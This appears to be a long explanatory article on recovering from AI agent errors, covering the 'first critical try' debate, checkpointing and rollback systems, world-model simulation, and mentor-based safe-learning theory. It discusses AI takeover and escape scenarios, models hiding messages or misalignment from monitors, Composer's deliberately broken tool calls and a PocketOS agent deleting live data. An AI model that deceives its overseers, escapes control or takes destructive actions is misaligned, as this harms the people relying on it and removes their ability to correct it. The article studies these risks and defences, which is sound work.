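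One remedy is to make the model choose among good answers at random, since random choices carry no message. Getting the right kind of randomness is hard because most random programs don't work, and the problem is still open. *Unexploitable search* proposes a zero-sum game between AI systems in which, at equilibrium, no system exploits the open choices. UK AISI also wants researchers to test existing methods that encourage varied outputs on tasks with a hidden harmful goal.

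### The first critical try

All of these methods assume that people can still correct the system after the next error. Researchers have long disagreed about whether this holds for AI development as a whole.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the best-known argument against relying on correction after an error. *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, notes that scientists usually have unlimited time and retries. Alignment, he argues, has to work on the "first critical try", the first time that an AI system is powerful enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. He claims that people are not on course to solve this problem in time, but doesn't say that it is impossible in principle.

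Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, restates the argument with examples from engineering and war. The example closest to online training is the Mars lander Viking 1. Its engineers knew they could never reach it for repairs, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update to the battery software accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, and NASA permanently lost contact with it. In Christiano's terms, thousands of routine decisions had been low-stakes, but this update was high-stakes because it could destroy the means of correction.

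NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours had leaked through a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and could test the parts on Earth, but no test reproduced 11 months of zero gravity.

Yudkowsky also answers the objection that people will get many attempts at smaller problems. He says a company can redesign a running shoe many times, but its founders usually get only one chance to make the company succeed. France could learn from each battle in 1940, but it could not go back to 1929 and extend the Maginot Line, its chain of border forts.

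He accepts that people can learn from weaker AI systems, but argues that every survivable experiment involves a system that can't take over and, if it reasons correctly, will conclude that it can't. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. The evidence that models can often recognize tests gives this worry some support, although it doesn't show that they are waiting for a chance to seize power.

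A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay recast the argument as a comparison between how fast a system goes off course and how fast people can correct it. People could no longer correct Viking once it lost its antenna. Nobody corrected the Mars Observer because no sensor detected the leak. France expected Germany to advance more slowly, and its own army to respond faster, than they did. On this reading, "one try" is the extreme case of correcting a system too slowly to prevent the damage.

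### Learning from smaller failures

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try, but says Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that nobody can learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expects people to learn a great deal from them, as in ordinary research and development. In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky denies ever having held that nobody can learn from them, and some of the argument since has been about who misread whom.

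In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith suggests that developers might catch an AI system in a failed attempt to take over and learn from the attempt. He also points out that people sometimes get a complex technical project right the first time by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones, as with the moon landing.

Shimi had used the same space programme to support the opposite conclusion. Apollo's engines shook violently and its metal sheets warped, and the engineers tested and rebuilt until the parts stopped breaking. Shimi thinks alignment researchers can't work this way with powerful systems. The two writers agree on how Apollo succeeded, but differ on whether powerful AI can be tested safely in conditions as close to actual use as Apollo's tests were to the flight.

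Carlsmith also asks whether a critical try has to happen at all. He ties the idea to the first point at which AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried, and distinguishes four cases:

- **Unilateral:** one AI agent could take over alone. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to avoid this by keeping the rest of the world strong relative to any one system.
- **Coordination:** a group of agents could take over by working together. This is harder to avoid, because people will probably rely on some AI agents to restrain others.
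- **Short-term correlation:** people would lose control if many agents sought power at around the same time, even without a common plan. A war, or one agent's visible attempt, might prompt the others.
- **Long-term correlation:** the same could happen over a longer period. If two agents escape six months apart, people have time to deal with one before the other.

Keeping any one agent from becoming strong enough to take over would lower ρ, and the six months between escapes would allow for a longer latency. Carlsmith's proposals would therefore bring the world closer to Christiano's low-stakes setting, though Carlsmith doubts that people can keep it there if they use highly superintelligent agents throughout the economy.

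The most useful recent reply is Sam Marks's comment under Yudkowsky's essay. Marks accepts that each new level of capability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, but he argues that this chance depends heavily on preparation with weaker systems. Such preparation includes studying them, using them to do safety research, and making the world harder to attack. How much it helps depends on the time available and on how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. He thinks Yudkowsky often explains how this preparation can fail but rarely engages with the best reasons to expect it to work.

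Suppose AI passes through ten levels of capability, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is about 9.6%. If people learn enough at each level to halve the risk at the next, the total is just under 2%. But if the chance jumps to 50% at the level where AI systems could first win a conflict with people, nine safe levels make little difference. Historical analogies can't settle which of these is closest to the truth. One commenter on the essay similarly complained that the disagreement is over how much will transfer from weaker systems, which the essay doesn't try to measure.

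*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that the methods that aligned GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4, as long as developers can handle each small step between models, such as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. It adds that the sudden jump in capability Yudkowsky expected has not happened, even though AI already does much of the work in AI research.

Critics of raising a model's abilities in small steps reply that this is safe only if problems also appear gradually. The developer is relying on the model not to do anything drastic before the defences catch up. One critic adds that the evidence for each new model's alignment has been getting weaker. This critic says Anthropic's methods for detecting misalignment rely substantially on its models being unable to hide it, which is becoming less certain.

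Whether developers can correct a system after it errs therefore depends largely on what kind of failure comes first. Cursor caught Composer's deliberately broken tool calls, and the PocketOS deletion was obvious within hours. Failures like these give developers the chances to iterate that Christiano and Marks are counting on, but a model that behaved well until it could no longer be stopped would give them no such chance.

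## Restoring or simulating the world

Retraining changes what a model does next, but it doesn't repair damage the model has already done. A developer who wants to try the same situation again has to restore it. Engineers have therefore been making more of an agent's environment restorable, so that fewer of its actions have permanent effects. Where they can't, they sometimes let the agent try its actions in a simulation first.

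### A task in five steps

Suppose an agent at the rental firm has to get a damaged car repaired:

1. It reads the garage's estimate.
2. It enters the repair in the firm's accounts file.
3. It starts a program that loads the accounts into memory and matches bills to cars.
4. It books a tow truck, which the firm can cancel for $25.
5. It pays the garage $1,200 by bank transfer.

In step 2 the agent enters the wrong car. The tow truck is now due to collect a working car, and the garage has $1,200 for a repair it won't make.

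### Saving files and running programs

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of part of the agent state or the world state. Copying every file at each step would be slow, so *Planarian* (2026) uses a file system that writes each change to a new place on the disk and leaves the old data unchanged. It also uses the Linux tool CRIU to save running programs, including the contents of their memory.

If the developer restored only the accounts file, the matching program would still have the wrong car in memory and might write it back. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a similar system that restores files and programs together. It also notes that two popular agent frameworks save only the agent's own progress, so restoring a save can't undo the effects of a command.

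Restoring a full checkpoint from just before step 2 undoes steps 2 and 3 exactly, but it doesn't cancel the tow truck or return the $1,200. If the developer has also restored the agent's context, the agent has no record of the booking or the payment, so it will probably book another truck and pay the $1,200 again.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, demonstrated a duplicate payment of this kind in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. They also examined 12 checkpointing systems. Some save the conversation and the list of finished tasks, others save workspace files, and the most thorough save a whole virtual machine with its running programs. None of them restores payment services or mailboxes to their earlier state.

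The usual remedy is to keep a record of completed actions that the rollback doesn't touch. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) mentions Crab, a recovery system that gives a restored agent the stored response to a completed action so the agent doesn't repeat it. A payment service can also help by accepting a unique number with each payment and ignoring later requests with the same number. The number has to be tied to the task, because an agent that makes up a new one after the restore will still pay twice.

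### Compensating for earlier steps

Compensating actions deal with some of what a checkpoint can't restore. The agent works backwards, asking the garage for a refund, cancelling the truck, stopping the program and putting the old entry back in the accounts. If the garage agrees, the mistake costs the firm $25 and causes some delay. If the garage refuses, the firm has lost $1,200.

Undoing everything also discards good work. Zhai and colleagues' selective method goes back only to the earliest action that conflicts with what the user now wants. They prove that this has the lowest cost, provided that going further back never makes the undoing cheaper. But the method looks for conflicts only among compensable and irreversible actions. In the garage task, it would go back to just before the tow truck and leave the wrong car in the accounts, so the agent would have to notice that entry while replanning.

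The main experiment had 1,008 runs, 144 for each method, with DeepSeek-V3 as the agent. A full restart wasted 14.6 times as many completed steps as the selective method and needed 3.44 undo calls per run instead of 0.78, which matters if each call incurs a cancellation fee. The selective method's runs used about 17% more tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, so it didn't save computing. An agent that knew the user's final wishes from the start scored 3.79 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.07 for the selective method. All the tools were simulated, so the experiment can't show how often a real garage refuses a refund.

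### Holding actions back

Cancelling an action before it happens is usually easier than undoing it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds back the effects of a whole task. Changes to files go into a shadow copy, which the agent can read as if the changes were real. Outgoing actions, such as messages and payments, wait in an outbox. At the end of the task, Cordon checks everything together and either releases it or discards it. In the garage task, the check could compare the car in the accounts with the car on the estimate. If they differed, Cordon would discard the booking and the payment before either took effect.

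Checking a whole task can reveal problems that no single step shows. In an example from *Cordon*, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarizes the log and posts the summary to the team's chat. Each step is routine, but the post may expose the key. Cordon records which results the agent derived from which, so the check can follow the key from the log to the chat.

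The researchers tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. An unprotected agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Methods adapted from existing defences stopped 14 and detected another 5 only afterwards, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers had built these workflows around five types of risk, so this result shows mainly that the checks work on the problems they were written for. Even if the workflows had been a random sample of real ones, the 95% upper bound on the share that Cordon misses would be about 6%.

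Staging also has trouble when the agent needs a reply to an action. The garage may want to know when the truck will arrive, but the tow company can't confirm a time for a booking that is still in the outbox. Either the developer releases the booking early or the agent continues with a guess. The truck may also be busy by the time Cordon releases the booking. After a release, Cordon can only keep a record and help with compensation.

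A sensible design for the garage task would combine these methods. It would checkpoint the file and the program, book the truck at once because a mistake costs only $25, and hold the payment until someone or something has checked it.

### Agents that rewind their own work

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide when to return to an earlier checkpoint, while most checkpointing systems leave that choice to a person or a fixed rule. The system saves the agent's context and workspace files before every decision. An agent that gets stuck picks a checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. The system then restores the context and files, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

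They tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements. Whenever the agent submitted its work, a program reported back the first unmet requirement. With GPT-5.4, the success rate was 62.2% without rewinding and 87.8% with it.

One task, run with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, shows why rewinding can help. The agent had to repair a software library while preserving six deliberately broken test files. It ran a cataloguing tool with the wrong setting, and the tool overwrote the six files with valid ones. An agent that carried on from there tried to recreate the broken files but couldn't match the originals. Restarting brought the files back but discarded the finished repairs, and none of the 26 restarts met every requirement. The agent that could rewind went back to just before it ran the tool, kept its repairs and chose the right setting.

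When the researchers turned off file restoration and restored only the agent's context, the success rate fell to 43.9%, well below that of agents that never went back to an earlier state. Restoring only the context can be worse than restoring nothing, because the agent then works from a transcript that no longer matches its files.

These tasks used real software, but the system restores only the files in the workspace. In the garage task, it would restore the accounts and leave the matching program, the truck and the payment as they were. Whether the agent paid twice would depend on whether its note mentioned the first payment.

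In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) focus on what the agent should remember after a rollback. In a simulated house, for example, the key may still be in the second drawer, but the agent is no longer holding it. Their method, *rollback-induced reflection*, keeps general facts and lessons from the abandoned attempt and removes claims about the agent's current situation. A reviewing model decides when to go back, either on request or at intervals that shorten when progress looks doubtful. It then looks for the latest checkpoint from which the agent can avoid the obstacle.

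The method raised the average success rate by up to 6.57 percentage points over the best alternative, from 62.86% to 69.43% with DeepSeek-V3. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, it succeeded 76.75% of the time, compared with 70.48% when it kept the lessons without rolling back and 69.37% when it rolled back without the lessons. Two of the three benchmarks were simulated text worlds. The third, GAIA, consists of open-ended questions that require tools, and the researchers restored the workspace files for it. The gain on GAIA was smaller, and with one model an older method that never rolls back did slightly better.

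In both systems, the agent keeps information from earlier attempts after a rewind, so the next attempt is not a new sample from the same starting point. This information helps the agent finish a task, but a developer who wants to measure how often the agent fails has to restore the world without passing it on.

### What a restore leaves behind

Traces of an abandoned attempt can also survive a reset unintentionally. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes *incomplete restoration*, in which the environment returns to its earlier state but the agent's history, its stored memory or the model server's cache does not. The paper cites a finding that such traces changed 25 of 63 decisions.

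Zhang and Yang (2026) report in *Aborted but Not Forgotten* that a model can continue as if text deleted from its transcript were still there, because of the server's cache. To avoid processing the same text again for every new word, the server stores the model's intermediate results for the text so far. When an application rejects a proposed course of action and deletes it from the transcript, the server may still keep the results computed from it.

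Zhang and Yang gave seven open models nine versions of a task in which the agent had to deliver a sensitive document. Text that had been deleted from the transcript named an unauthorized recipient. In 25 of the 63 cases, the agent sent the document to that recipient, although the name appeared nowhere in the text it received when deciding. Rebuilding the cache from the remaining transcript prevented this every time. When the researchers replaced only the name in the deleted text with neutral words of the same length, none of the 25 failures recurred, so the deleted content had caused them.

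The overall rate of 40% is a poor guide to any particular system, because two of the models failed in all nine versions and three never failed. The problem also occurs only if the server keeps a session's cache after the rejection. Some servers reuse a cache only for text that is in the new request, and those are not affected. Still, the finding qualifies Zhai and colleagues' claim that a developer can always roll back an agent by truncating its context, because the developer also has to make sure that the deleted text is cleared from the server's cache.

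Outside services are harder to restore than caches. Stripe, for example, kept billing customers who were missing from PocketOS's database. In a June 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, fewer than for any other operation on an agent's stored state. That count includes repairing an agent's own records, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and reversing outside effects such as payments. They conclude that reversing outside effects is the rarest of these and the most important, because no repair inside the agent can substitute for it.

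### Planning with predicted outcomes

When an agent can't undo an action, it can use a world model to predict the result before acting. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, used language models as world models for web-browsing agents. Their method, WebDreamer, was a response to tree search, which has to carry out every action it considers.

At each step, WebDreamer proposes several actions. For each one, a model writes a short description of how the page would change. Another model call gives the predicted page a score of 1 if it completes the task, 0.5 if it is on the right track and 0 if it is wrong. The agent averages the scores over several predictions, carries out the best action, looks at the real page and starts again. If o is the current page, the chosen action is the a that maximizes

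score(sim(o, a)),

where sim is the prediction. An agent can therefore reject "Place order" without placing the order.

Gu and colleagues compared several versions on copies of websites and on live ones. These are percentages of tasks completed:

| Method | Copied sites (VisualWebArena) | Live sites (Online-Mind2Web) | Live sites (Mind2Web-Live) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
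| Tree search | 26.2 | not feasible | not feasible |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o predicts | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| WebDreamer, small model without special training | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| WebDreamer, same small model after training | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |

The agents were weak by today's standards, but the comparison is still useful. Prediction gave most of the benefit of tree search on the copied sites in about a quarter of the time, and it also worked on live sites that nobody could reset. The benefit depended heavily on the quality of the predictions. With the untrained small model, looking ahead was slightly worse than not looking ahead on two of the three benchmarks.

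WebDreamer worked best when it predicted only one step ahead. Predictions tend to get worse the further ahead they go, because each one builds on the errors of the last. An agent that looks only one step ahead will miss any harm that appears later.

### Training inside a simulation

Simulated environments can also replace real ones during training. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that practising in the real world is expensive, risks harm and exposes private data, and that real situations can't be reproduced. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) trained agents on tool responses invented by a language model, without building the tools, and reports consistent gains across several benchmarks. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) also trains agents on invented experience and reports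 that what they learn transfers to the original environments.

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of such simulations more directly. They trained small language models on tens of thousands of recorded interactions to predict an environment's next response. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, one model's predictions exactly matched the true response 99.87% of the time. The figure was 79.05% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48.9% for responses from a varied collection of software tools.

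Agents then carried out whole tasks inside the trained simulator, and the researchers replayed the same actions in the original environment. The replayed plans succeeded 96% as often as agents that had worked in the original environment in ALFWorld, and 67% as often in WebShop. If every wrong prediction in WebShop had ruined the plan, and errors were independent, only about 31% of five-step plans would have worked, so many of the errors were evidently harmless, such as a search result with different wording.

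These results suggest that agents can learn a lot about orderly environments from simulated practice, but less about open-ended ones. However, the "original" environments were also software, and none included a supplier who remembers an earlier offer or a bank that takes three days to reply.

*Agent-World* (2026) distinguishes simulators in which a language model makes up each response from environments that a model writes once as a program, with a database and working tools. The program is more consistent. If an agent deletes a customer's record, no later search will find it, whereas a language model may describe the customer again ten steps later. A program can also produce a rare outcome that has never appeared in any recorded data, but only if someone thought to include the conditions that trigger it.

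### The outcomes a simulator has rarely seen

An error in a training simulator may teach the agent a bad habit, but developers have some chance of catching it before release. Errors have more immediate consequences when an agent uses a simulator to decide whether an irreversible action is safe. The simulator must then predict damaging outcomes accurately, even though it has the least data on them.

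Suppose a company trains a simulator on 100,000 recorded commands, five of which destroyed data. A simulator that always predicts "no data lost" would be right 99.995% of the time but miss all five destructive commands. An average like the ones in *From Word to World* would barely reflect those misses. *False Prophets* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier evaluations and warns that a single wrong prediction can let a harmful command through.

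The company could instead measure accuracy on the destructive commands alone. If it keeps all five out of training and the simulator predicts all five correctly, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is still about 45%. Keeping them out also leaves no destructive examples to train on.

The way developers collect data can make the shortage worse. Gu and colleagues gathered more than 3.1 million examples by having a program click, type and select at random on public websites. Such a program will rarely complete a purchase, which takes an account and a card. They also filtered out "potentially harmful data". If that included damaging actions as well as offensive pages, the filter removed some of the examples that a safety check would need most. Li and colleagues recorded GPT-4o's actions in four of their five environments and found that a simulator's benefit depends heavily on how wide a range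 of behaviour its training data covers.

Better data wouldn't solve every case, because the agent may not have observed the fact that decides the outcome. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) lists, among the common failures of simulators, cases where two different states look alike and the agent takes an irreversible action that suits only one of them. The PocketOS agent was in that position, because nothing in its view of the staging environment showed that the volume also held live data.

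Suppose one staging volume in 200 is shared in this way. Even a perfect simulator would predict a harmless deletion 199 times out of 200. If the agent drew three predictions, as WebDreamer might, there would be a 98.5% chance that none showed any loss. It would need about 600 predictions for a 95% chance of seeing the danger at least once. A simulator that reported the probability directly would be more useful, since a 0.5% chance of losing the whole business is reason enough to stop.

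Searching for the best predicted outcome makes a simulator's errors more harmful. *Agentic World Modeling* notes that a planner will systematically exploit loopholes in its simulator. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a migration without a backup is safe, skipping the backup will look faster and equally good, so the planner will skip it every time. A simulator that is wrong about very few actions can still mislead an agent often if those actions look best.

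Agents also have to use the simulator well. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) offered agents a simulator as an optional tool and found that they rarely called it. When they did, they often misread the result or kept replanning without making progress.

Developers can fill some of the gaps by building disposable copies of a company's systems, deleting databases in them by every route they can think of, and training the simulator on the results. This should help with known dangers. For unknown dangers, it seems wise to trust the simulator more when it predicts harm than when it predicts safety, since wrongly predicting harm causes a delay, while wrongly predicting safety may lead to lost data. *Agentic World Modeling* also recommends that agents gather evidence as they plan. Before deleting the volume, the PocketOS agent could have looked up which services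 were using it, without changing anything or needing a prediction.

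## Acting safely without resets

An agent that can neither undo an action nor predict its result can still ask someone who knows better, keep to actions it has seen done safely, or stay in situations from which it knows how to return. Developers of coding agents rely mainly on asking, usually by having a person approve the agent's commands. Theorists have proved that asking can work even when mistakes are permanent, but their proofs assume mentors who never tire and who choose the action instead of approving the agent's choice.

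### Getting through every step

Plaut and colleagues set out a model of asking for help in 2024. At each step t, the agent sees a situation x_t and either chooses an action y_t or asks a mentor, who then picks the action. Let μ_t(x_t, y_t) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product

μ₁(x₁, y₁) × μ₂(x₂, y₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T).

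If every step is 99.99% safe, the agent has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps.

Regret in this model is the mentor's product minus the agent's. As T grows, regret should go to zero and the number of questions should grow more slowly than T, so that the agent gradually learns to act alone. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never observes μ_t, just as a driver who gets home safely doesn't know how likely a crash was.

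To use those answers, the agent has to apply them to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*: if the mentor's action in situation x′ is safe there, it is nearly as safe in a situation x close by. Writing π^m(x) for the mentor's action in x, they require that

|μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for some constant L. For example, if the mentor restarts a server while 40 people are using it, restarting it with 41 users should be about as safe.

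### Constant questions or near-certain catastrophe

Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalization alone is not enough to avoid catastrophe. If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret goes to 1, which means that the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe even though the mentor never does.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and an answer about one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 equal sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. If L is 1 and the situations range from 0 to 1, a wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. With about 450,000 wrong actions, the agent's chance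 of getting through all million steps safely is roughly 1 in 77,000.

The agent fails because the mentor's policy is too complicated to learn from a few answers. The theorem no longer applies if the policy belongs to a known set that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless. One measure of how hard a set is to learn is its *VC dimension*. For policies with two actions, this is the largest number of situations for which the set contains every possible combination of choices. In the proof, it equals the number of sections, which grows without limit. For rules of the form "delete a backup if it is more than x days old", it is 1, because no such rule deletes a newer backup and keeps an older one.

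With a finite VC dimension, the situations must also be *smooth*, meaning nobody can concentrate them on a few carefully chosen difficult cases. A finite Littlestone dimension is a stricter condition that removes this requirement, because it limits the number of mistakes that even an adversary can force.

### When to ask

Under either condition, the agent can use a fairly simple algorithm. This is the version from the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues:

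1. The agent keeps a weight for each policy that the mentor might be following, and uses the weights to propose an action.
2. It searches its record of unfamiliar situations for cases where the mentor took the proposed action. If the nearest is more than a distance ε away, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and adds the case to the record.
3. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.
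4. Now and then it also asks in a familiar situation, chosen at random, and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.

The search covers actions as well as situations, so an agent that has often seen the mentor restart a server still has to ask before deleting it.

The random questions keep the number of wrong proposals small. The distance check limits the harm from each wrong proposal, because the mentor took the same action in a situation no more than ε away. A wrong action therefore adds at most Lε to the risk, by local generalization.

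The 2024 model covers only the avoidance of catastrophe. The 2025 theorem also covers reward, in environments with traps, no resets and infinitely many possible states. It uses the stricter definition of regret, under which an agent that ends up in Hell has failed. Both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than about

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation.

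With n = 5, the exponent is 11/12, and for a million steps the bound is about 316,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the theorem, ε is T^(−1/6), or 0.1, and the agent asks roughly 316,000 random questions. That leaves about three wrong proposals, each adding up to 0.1 to the risk (with L = 1), so the total added risk is about 0.32. The proof multiplies this total by the million steps because one lasting mistake can spoil every later step.

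The agent might therefore ask on a third of its steps and still lose a third of the possible reward. Halving these shares would take 4,096 times as many steps, and reducing them to 1% would take about 10²⁴ steps. With 20 dimensions, the bound for a million steps is about 720,000. Plaut and colleagues call such bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They suggest starting the agent with a set of the mentor's past decisions, so that it doesn't have to ask about every kind of situation. For now, the theorem mainly shows that an agent can become self-sufficient in a world with traps.

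### An advisor who is merely sane

An earlier guarantee requires less skill from the mentor. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) assumes an advisor who never takes an action that leads into a trap and takes an optimal action with probability greater than some small ε. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* introduced a similar condition in 2017 to replace the much stronger assumption that the optimal action is always the advisor's most likely choice.

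Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's habits, and discards any that become too improbable. It picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action in the current situation. If one does, the action might lead into a trap, so the agent lets the advisor decide.

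Suppose the agent at the rental firm is about to delete some old log files. It can go ahead if, under every remaining hypothesis, there is some chance that the firm's administrator would delete such files.

The agent can outperform its advisor. For example, an administrator advising it might avoid every trap but pick the best action only 5% of the time. Because the agent sees the rewards, it can learn which of the administrator's safe actions is best. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent approaches its mentor's performance.

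Kosoy's bounds also look much smaller before all their factors are included. Over a horizon of a million steps, they are about 31,600 for regret and 32 for the number of delegations, leaving out the other factors. One of those factors is the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5. With 100 hypotheses, it multiplies the regret bound by 1,000 and takes it far above a million, the most the agent could lose. The bound is then informative only for horizons longer than a trillion steps. The proof also assumes a finite number of states, so with enough time the agent could ask about every one.

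### Whether there is such a mentor

These guarantees make the agent only about as safe as its mentor. If the mentor causes a catastrophe once in 10,000 steps, an agent that matches the mentor will cause one about as often. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes application altogether if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

Kosoy's assumption is harder to meet because it allows no exceptions. Suppose the administrator has a one-in-a-billion chance of typing a command that destroys the live database. The agent checks only whether the administrator has any chance of typing it, so the command passes, and the check would not stop the agent from using it routinely.

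The mentor must also be available. At 30 seconds each, answering 316,000 questions would take more than 2,600 hours, or over a year of full-time work. In both models, the mentor answers immediately, but a real agent that encounters something strange at 3 a.m. may have to stop until morning, which is also risky if the agent runs the nightly backups.

The agent also has to know when to ask. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can measure exactly how far a situation is from earlier ones, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Nobody has built such a detector. They also assume that the agent sees everything relevant about its situation. The PocketOS agent didn't, so if a mentor had earlier deleted a few ordinary staging volumes, the agent would have judged this volume familiar and deleted it without asking.

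### Assuming the worst

An agent can also handle uncertainty by being pessimistic. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that considers many possible models of the world. It ranks them by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a share β of its belief. It then chooses the policy whose worst result among the kept models is best:

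π^β = argmax over π of (min over kept models ν of V_ν^π),

where V_ν^π is the value of policy π if model ν is true.

Suppose the agent has four models, with probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and β is 0.95, so it keeps the first three. Deleting a certain volume is worth 0.9 in the first two models but 0 in the third, where the volume holds live data. Leaving it alone is worth 0.5 in every model. An agent that maximized average value would delete the volume, since deleting it is worth at least 0.81 on average. The pessimistic agent leaves it alone because deleting it is worth 0 in the worst model it kept. With β at 0.85, however, it would drop the third model and delete the volume.

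Pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor. The agent defers to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent's own worst case, or when every action has a worst case of zero. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring goes to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. For example, if heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives ½, and the mentor chooses between them by flipping a coin, the agent learns to favour heads.

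The safety theorem covers any event that has never happened, as long as a computer can check for it within certain limits. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause the event. Nobody has to describe the event in advance or even know that it is bad.

The proof uses an imaginary model that matches the real world until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Nothing the agent has seen so far can count against this model. If β is high enough, the agent keeps it, and causing the event then has a worst case of zero. The probability that the agent never causes the event first is at least

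1 − (1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the probability that the agent initially gives the true model and c is how probable the imaginary model is compared with the true one. If w is 1 in 100 and c is 1 in 1,000, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act alone at first should raise w and make a lower β sufficient.

This guarantee has major limitations. The agent is as wary of new successes as of new disasters, so it would not adopt a better way of running the firm's bookings unless the mentor had tried it first. Once the mentor has deliberately deleted a live database, deletion has a precedent and the theorem no longer rules it out, though it may still rule out something narrower, such as deleting one without a backup. For general environments, nobody can compute the agent's beliefs in practice. The safety theorem covers the agent's whole lifetime, but the results on reward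 and on deferring to the mentor hold only in the long run, with no bound for any finite time. Plaut and colleagues also note that the reward guarantee measures performance from the agent's current situation, so it does not penalize earlier mistakes.

### Learning the way back

An agent may need less help if it can create its own resets. In 1993 Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire used *homing sequences* to learn how an unknown machine works without resetting it. A homing sequence is a fixed series of actions whose results reveal which state the learner has reached. For example, someone lost in a ring of four rooms, only one of which has a window, can work out where they are by walking clockwise through the next three. If they see the window in the second of these, they are now one room past it. If they never see it, they started in the room with the window and are now three rooms past it. Whenever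 the learner repeats the sequence and gets the same results, it is back in the same state and can continue the experiment.

In 2005 Eyal Even-Dar, Sham Kakade and Yishay Mansour extended this approach to environments with chance events and hidden states, using an approximate reset that the agent carries out itself. They assumed the environment has no traps.

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network policy to return the environment to its starting state, alongside a policy that attempts the task. Before the agent takes an action a in state s, the system estimates Q_reset(s, a), which in the simplest case is the chance that the reset policy can return to the starting state afterwards. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent starts to return instead of taking the action. A person resets the environment only if several attempts to return fail.

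In a simulated task where a robot pushes a puck, the system eventually did as well as ordinary training while using half as many manual resets. In another task, where a running robot could fall off a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many resets as ordinary training and earned more reward. Raising the threshold made the agent more careful. In a small grid world, raising it from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning.

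*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) introduced *proactive agent interventions* (PAINT), a method in which the agent calls for a reset when it judges that it is stuck. A classifier estimates the probability that the agent could still get back to where it started, and the agent asks for help when that probability falls below 50%. The person who resets the environment also marks where the agent first got stuck. The agent stays stuck from then on, so the person can find that point by repeatedly halving the record, which takes about 17 judgments for a run of 100,000 states.

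On simulated tasks with a robot arm, the agent needed around 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods, including *Leave no Trace*. In a maze, the researchers needed about 3,260 labels to cover 200,000 states. The classifier can raise false alarms, particularly if the agent meets irreversible states only late in training.

Recent work trains language agents to recover from their own errors. *PivotOPD* (2026) collected 72 mistakes from ALFWorld, the simulated household, and had agents continue from just after each one. In one case the agent had picked up a tomato instead of an egg. The untrained model put the tomato in the microwave and never found the egg, while the trained model put the tomato down and fetched the egg. Over all 72 mistakes, the trained model recovered about nine times as often. The researchers could replay each mistake because the household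 was simulated, and all of the mistakes could be corrected.

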